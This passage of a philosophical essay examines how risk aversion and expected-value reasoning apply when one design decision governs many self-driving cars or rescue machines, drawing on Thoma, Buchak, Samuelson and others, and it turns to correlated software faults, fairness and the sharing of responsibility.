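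Someone also has to supply the credences. If the 0.6 and 0.4 come from the company's ethicists, the car is a proxy for the company, and if they come from a survey, it is closer to a proxy for the public. A company could instead let each owner enter her own credences, but she might then give a credence of 1 to the theory that her own life matters most, and the pedestrian would be no safer than with the egoistic knob.

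## One decision repeated across many machines

When a company chooses one weight for a pedestrian's life, every car that runs its software acts on that weight. Thoma thinks the two accepted differences, codification and considered judgement, leave this out. A driver faces at most one unavoidable crash in her life, but a designer decides how thousands of cars will respond to thousands of such crashes. Thoma calls this a compound decision problem. Before there were such machines, usually nobody faced that decision. Legislators set speed limits and hospitals wrote guidelines, but drivers and nurses made their own choices within those rules.

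Thoma argues that when outcomes are uncertain, the right decision can depend on how many cars it applies to, even if no car affects any other. So, for example, swerving could be right for one car but wrong for a thousand cars in the same position.

### Expected value and caution

The expected value of an option is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. A 50% chance of £300 has an expected value of £150, so a risk-neutral person prefers it to a certain £100. Many people would take the £100, which economists can explain by saying that extra money matters less the more one has. In a seminar, Thoma illustrated this by setting the utility of a sum of money equal to its square root. The certain £100 then has a utility of 10, and the gamble has an expected utility of about 8.7.

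Lives are different, because the third person rescued matters as much as the first. Someone who still prefers saving one person for certain to a 50% chance of saving three is cautious about value itself, which Thoma calls pure risk aversion. Lara Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* (2013) defends a theory that permits it. An agent starts from the worse outcome and adds the possible improvement, multiplied by a function $r$ of its probability $p$:

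$$REU = u_{\text{worse}} + r(p)\,(u_{\text{better}} - u_{\text{worse}})$$

If $r(p) = p$, this is ordinary expected utility. If $r(p) = p^2$, a 50% chance of an improvement counts for only 25%.

Designers usually aim for machines without this kind of caution. The standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig defines a rational agent as one that selects the action it expects to maximise its performance measure, and Thoma points out that such an agent is risk neutral about whatever its objective function measures. Engineers can still build caution into the function, for example by scoring a crash that kills two people as worse than two crashes that kill one each. If the function counts every death equally, a machine of the standard kind minimises the average number of deaths.

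### One rescue and a hundred

Thoma imagines an automated rescue centre that can send its only team to one of two fatal accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody, which is 1.5 lives on average. Thoma thinks many people would choose the certain rescue even with time to deliberate, and that this is neither irrational nor immoral. Buchak's formula with $r(p) = p^2$ also favours the certain rescue, since it values the gamble at 0.75 lives.

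Now suppose a designer has to settle 100 such choices at once, all in the same way. The certain rescues save 100 people, and the gambles save 150 on average. The gambles do worse only if 33 or fewer succeed, and if they are independent the probability of that is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{33} \binom{100}{k} \frac{1}{2^{100}} \approx 0.0004$$

or about 0.04%. Thoma gives the figure as less than 0.5%, which is correct but makes the gambles look riskier than they are. The cautious person with $r(p) = p^2$ also changes sides, because the formula values the 100 gambles together at about 141 lives.

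The effect depends on how far apart the options are in average lives saved. Thoma also mentions a version in which the chance of saving three is only 34%, so the gamble saves 1.02 lives on average. After 100 repetitions, there is still a 46% chance that the gambles will have saved fewer people than the certain rescues. Reducing that chance to 1% would take about 27,000 repetitions, and few rescue services will ever make that many decisions of this kind.

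### A lane change, once and 100,000 times

In Thoma's other case, a self-driving car in the left lane of a British dual carriageway approaches a person stumbling at the roadside. Another car, carrying two people, is coming up behind in the right lane. If the self-driving car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing the person at the roadside. If it changes lanes, there is a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills both people in the other car. Its own passenger is safe either way. Staying causes 0.003 deaths on average and changing lanes causes 0.002, but Thoma thinks many people would stay, to rule out killing two people.

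Over 100,000 independent cases, staying kills 300 people on average and changing lanes kills 200. Thoma puts the chance of fewer than 250 deaths from staying at under 0.1%, but an exact calculation gives about 0.14%. The chance of more than 250 deaths from changing lanes is about 0.7%, as Thoma says. Compared directly, changing lanes has about a 0.009% chance, or one in 11,000, of killing more people than staying would.

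This case supports the reasonableness of caution less strongly than the rescue case does. With $r(p) = p^2$, Buchak's formula recommends changing lanes even when the choice is made only once. To prefer staying, a driver has to greatly exaggerate small risks, for instance by treating a 0.1% chance of disaster as if it were 3.2% and a 0.3% chance as if it were 5.5%. Some people probably do exaggerate risks this much, but it is less obvious that they would endorse doing so on reflection.

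### Samuelson's lunch bet

Thoma compares these cases to a bet that the economist Paul Samuelson described in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963). At lunch, Samuelson offered some colleagues a coin toss that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One refused, saying he would feel the loss of $100 more than the gain of $200, but offered to take 100 such bets. The arithmetic is the same as in the rescue, where the gamble gains two lives or loses one compared with saving one person for certain, so the colleague's chance of losing money over 100 tosses is also about 0.04%.

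Samuelson thought the colleague was making a mistake. Suppose the colleague would refuse a single toss however much he had won or lost so far. He would then refuse the hundredth toss if he could, so 100 tosses are worse for him than 99. By the same reasoning, 99 are worse than 98, and so on down to zero. If he maximises expected utility, he should therefore refuse the whole series, even though he is nearly certain to win overall.

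Applied to lives, the theorem implies that a consistently cautious designer would need strange values. Suppose each further life saved counts for 60% of the one before. However many people have already been saved, if saving one more is worth 1, a 50% chance of saving three more is worth half of 1 + 0.6 + 0.36, or 0.98. This designer always refuses this gamble, and also refuses 100 of them together. But the twentieth person saved then counts for less than a ten-thousandth of the first, and nobody should run a rescue service on that basis.

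Thoma avoids the charge of inconsistency by pointing out that the human coordinator and the designer are different agents. The coordinator faces one choice and the designer faces a hundred, so neither gives two answers to the same question. This defends the coordinator, but the designer must still decide whether the machine should choose as the coordinator would or as the designer would.

### What each answer costs

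Designers who want a machine to choose as its user would, on reflection, must sometimes make it cautious. On average, this saves 50 fewer people in every 100 rescues, and regulators would have to allow it. Thoma suggests that users could adjust their machines' attitude to risk, as some writers propose for ethics settings. When designers don't know a user's attitude, they could follow a principle for choosing on someone else's behalf and adopt the most cautious attitude that is reasonable. The principle makes good sense when the person they are choosing for also bears the risk. In the lane change the user doesn't bear it, and caution on her behalf exposes a stranger at the roadside to three times the risk that either person in the other car would have faced.

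Designers who start from the total across all the machines will make each machine risk-neutral. The rescue team will then save nobody half the time, when it could certainly have saved someone, and a local authority that would never have taken the gamble will have to explain this to a family. Companies or governments also gain control over choices they used to leave to individuals, on a matter about which reasonable people disagree. Thoma doesn't think either answer is obviously right and expects it to vary with the context. In the rescue case, though, 50 lives are a lot to give up to respect a coordinator's attitude to risk, especially as the lives aren't the coordinator's own.

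### When every car has the same fault

Both calculations assume that the cases are independent. Human drivers make mistakes for many different reasons, but cars with the same sensors and code may all make the same mistake. Suppose the engineers aren't sure how well the software judges the speed of cars coming up from behind. If it judges speed well, which is 90% likely, a lane change has a 0.05% chance of killing two people. If it has a hidden fault, which is 10% likely, that chance is 0.55%. The average is still 0.1%, so the risk for a single car is the same as before.

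| 100,000 cases | No fault (90%) | Hidden fault (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths if cars change lanes | 100 | 1,100 | 200 |
| Deaths if cars stay in lane | 300 | 300 | 300 |

The chance that changing lanes turns out worse has risen from 0.009% to about 10%, and further repetitions won't reduce it. A designer with the mild caution of $r(p) = p^2$ would still narrowly prefer changing lanes, but a somewhat more cautious one would not, and that choice would be hard to call unreasonable. So the number of cases supports risk neutrality only about errors that differ from car to car. For errors that the cars share, the designer is much like a person facing a single gamble, but with far more lives at stake.

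Unlike Samuelson's colleague, who had to commit to all 100 tosses, the designer can stop partway. After 10,000 lane changes, a company should have seen about five fatal crashes if the software works and about 55 if it doesn't. If the software is faulty, a company that keeps count can stop using it after around 110 deaths instead of 1,100. Counting helps much less if the fault appears in every car at once, for example after an overnight update.

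### One driver among many

A human coordinator's choice is also one of many in her society, although she controls only her own. Suppose there are 100 coordinators, all with the caution of $r(p) = p^2$. If each cares only about the people she rescues herself, each chooses the certain rescue. If each instead cares about how many people the whole group saves, she should do whatever the other 99 are doing. She should gamble if they are gambling, because the total is then already so uncertain that one more gamble hardly adds to the risk, and choose the certain rescue if they are choosing it. All of them would prefer that everyone gamble, so they would welcome a rule requiring it.

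Thoma says that a risk-averse individual would not endorse such a rule, because the cases are independent and nobody gains from coordination. That is true only of coordinators who care specifically about their own rescues. That concern is understandable, since a coordinator who saves nobody has to live with it, but the victims don't benefit from one coordinator sending the team rather than another. Thoma's third difference may therefore be partly one of control. There was already a reason to consider the total before machines made these decisions, but no one could act on it for everybody.

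Some people also face the same kind of risk repeatedly. *Is risk aversion irrational?* gives the example of someone who buys 100 laptops and will almost certainly save money by skipping the warranties. This might seem to show that nobody should buy a warranty for a single laptop either. Thoma accepts that drivers who take a certain risk very often may have reason to be neutral about it, but fatal dilemmas are too rare for this reasoning to apply.

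Philosophers disagree about how widely this reasoning applies. Thoma (2019) argues in *Risk aversion and the long run* that rational agents are guided by their attitudes to whole courses of action, and that Buchak's theory then recommends nearly the same choices as expected utility theory. Wilkinson (2021) replies in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* that such arguments are not grounds for rejecting theories that allow risk aversion. If Wilkinson is right, an individual may remain cautious over a lifetime of choices, but a company that settles 100,000 cases with one rule would still have to justify the extra deaths.

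### The person in the single case

A person whom the rescue team leaves behind gains nothing from the good results of the other 99 decisions. Patrick Lin raised a similar worry about self-driving cars in general. If they halved America's 32,000 annual road deaths, they might do it by saving 20,000 people and killing 4,000 others who would have lived. In *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014) reply that, judged by people's chances in advance, the cars are in their interest if they lower everyone's risk. The same is true of laminated windscreens, which occasionally delay a rescue. They add that this reply fails if the cars raise the risks of some identifiable group.

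The person at the certain rescue may belong to such a group. If the team goes to the other accident, this person loses a 100% chance of survival. If the team goes to the certain rescue, each of the three people at the other accident loses a 50% chance. Anyone who compares individual claims instead of adding them up will send the team to the one person every time in 100 repetitions, because repeating the choice with different victims doesn't change the strength of any claim. The argument from repetition is therefore a good reply to someone who chooses the certain rescue out of caution, but not to someone who chooses it because that victim has the strongest claim.

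In the lane change, by contrast, comparing individual claims favours changing lanes even when the decision is made only once, because the person at the roadside faces a 0.3% risk and each person in the other car faces only 0.1%.

Thoma sets fairness aside and assumes that the rescue centre can't choose at random. If it could, it might choose the certain rescue a third of the time, which would give each of the four victims a one-in-three chance of survival. Over 100 cases this would save about 133 people, fewer than always gambling but more than always choosing the certain rescue.

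### Whether decision theory can settle the matter

Keeling divides the work between ethics and decision theory. Trolley cases help only to determine what the car's utility function should track. Decision theory deals with the further problem of how to reason when outcomes are uncertain, and its best-known solution is to maximise expected utility. Keeling says there is no point in talking about expected utility until we know what utility is.

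Thoma thinks decision theorists should not settle questions of risk alone. In the rescue case, everyone can agree that all lives count equally and still disagree about where to send the team. Whether the machine should be cautious depends partly on whose choice it is making, which is a moral and political question.

Keeling defines outcomes very broadly, so he could reply that "nobody saved" is a worse outcome when the team has passed up a certain rescue than when it had no chance of saving anyone. If that worse outcome has a utility below −1, instead of 0, the certain rescue has the higher expected utility. Keeling can then keep his formula, but he can't get this number from trolley cases alone, because every outcome in them is known and the gamble is what makes this outcome worse.

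### Rules that change the road

Thoma's designer repeats the same choice with the same probabilities, but in practice people may behave differently once they know how the cars respond. *Why the moral machine is a monster* (Jaques, 2019) argues that an algorithm "isn't a person, it's a policy", so the right question is what kind of world a rule would create. If cars swerved onto the pavement to avoid people in the street, it would be safer to walk in the street. If they protected pedestrians only when they crossed legally, the rule would amount to a death penalty for jaywalking. If cars always spared children at the expense of the elderly, old people could no longer safely cross a supermarket car park.

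Jaques is right that a coded preference puts the same group at a disadvantage every time, whereas individual drivers who favour the young do so inconsistently. People who judge one crash at a time may not notice this. The car park example is exaggerated, though. A car doing 10 km/h on a dry surface stops about half a metre after the brakes take hold, so it will rarely have to choose between a child and a pensioner. A rule for very rare crashes may not change anyone's habits either. In the invented town where cars always swerved, the added lifetime risk to people who only walked was 1 in 10,000, which is hardly enough to make them avoid the pavement.

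Jaques also wants designers to question the options themselves. Guardrails, well-placed crossings and clear sightlines would make many dilemmas less likely, and a random choice might be fairest in those that remain. Changing the options can matter more than the attitude to risk. If refuges for people who break down halved the roadside risk in Thoma's lane-change example, cars that stayed in their lane would kill 150 people instead of 300, which is fewer than the 200 that changing lanes would kill. No carmaker can build the refuges by itself, so a highway authority would have to be involved.

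Cars also affect one another. Borenstein, Herkert and Miller (2017), in *Self-Driving Cars and Engineering Ethics*, call for system-level analysis, covering both the interactions of vehicles on the road and the wider network of manufacturers, regulators and the public. In one of their examples, a car leaving a crowded motorway and a car joining it are exactly side by side, and each needs the other's place. One must go first, but rival companies may not have agreed which, and a human driver in one of the cars may suddenly take over.

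A rule that works well in one car may fail when every car follows it. If two cars meet and both always give way when unsure, neither moves. Two human drivers would probably get past each other because one was more impatient. Borenstein and colleagues also ask whether people will exploit cautious cars by weaving among them. A manufacturer that tests its rule in today's traffic can't assume that the probabilities will stay the same when half the traffic follows the rule. No single manufacturer controls the whole system, so its designers see only part of the total that Thoma wants them to consider.

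### Who answers for a policy

Many writers say that designers, users and regulators share responsibility for what artificial agents do. *Three Scenarios with Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018), teaching material by Borenstein, Herkert and Miller, has the two merging cars collide. It asks students how much responsibility belongs to the designers of each car, the driver, the regulators and the designers of the system the cars use to communicate. Thoma thinks uncertain outcomes make it harder to defend sharing responsibility in this way. It may be unfair to blame users for a choice that makes sense only from a regulator's point of view. But if designers make cars cautious for their users' sake, it seems just as unfair to blame the designers for the extra deaths that result.

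The difficulty is smaller if each party is responsible for something different. The company can answer for the rule, the regulator for permitting it, and the user for maintaining the car and deciding to travel in it. None of them has to justify a choice from someone else's point of view. The engineers also don't have to settle every question of blame before they write the rule, although, as Thoma would point out, dividing responsibility this way doesn't tell them which rule to write.

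Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin consider what users owe when they can't intervene. Holding each user responsible for her own car's accidents would mean blaming a user whose car kills someone, but not the thousands who did nothing different and whose cars killed no one. This requires accepting moral luck, the idea that chance can affect how much blame a person deserves. The philosopher Thomas Nagel accepts it for people who are already at fault. On his view, a driver who goes slightly too fast deserves far more blame if a child runs out and dies than if the road stays empty, while a driver who is not at fault at all deserves no blame in either case.

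Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reply that no driver is entirely faultless, because everyone who uses a car knowingly puts others at some risk. Luck would then affect the blame of even the most careful driver, which they think absurd. A defender of Nagel could avoid this by saying that luck affects blame more when the fault is greater. Luck would then have only a tiny effect on a careful driver's blame, but the same would be true for the user of a well-maintained driverless car, so this defence would give little support to blaming her for a death.

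They conclude that users should be responsible only for the general risk they take, and should share the costs through a tax or compulsory insurance, perhaps based partly on mileage. Thoma thinks the point about luck is also a reason to consider the cases together when designing the cars. But how to share the costs can be decided separately from how to design the cars. Users could pay jointly for accidents whether the cars are cautious or risk-neutral, though cautious cars would cost them more.

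Insurance of this kind also fits Samuelson's account of why there is safety in numbers. An insurer that doubles the number of ships it covers also doubles its greatest possible loss. Dividing that loss among more people protects each of the insurer's owners. A million users can share the cost of compensating a family in the same way, but not the death itself. A common fund would at least have a financial reason to count the crashes from every manufacturer's cars, and so might notice a shared fault before the company responsible admitted to it.
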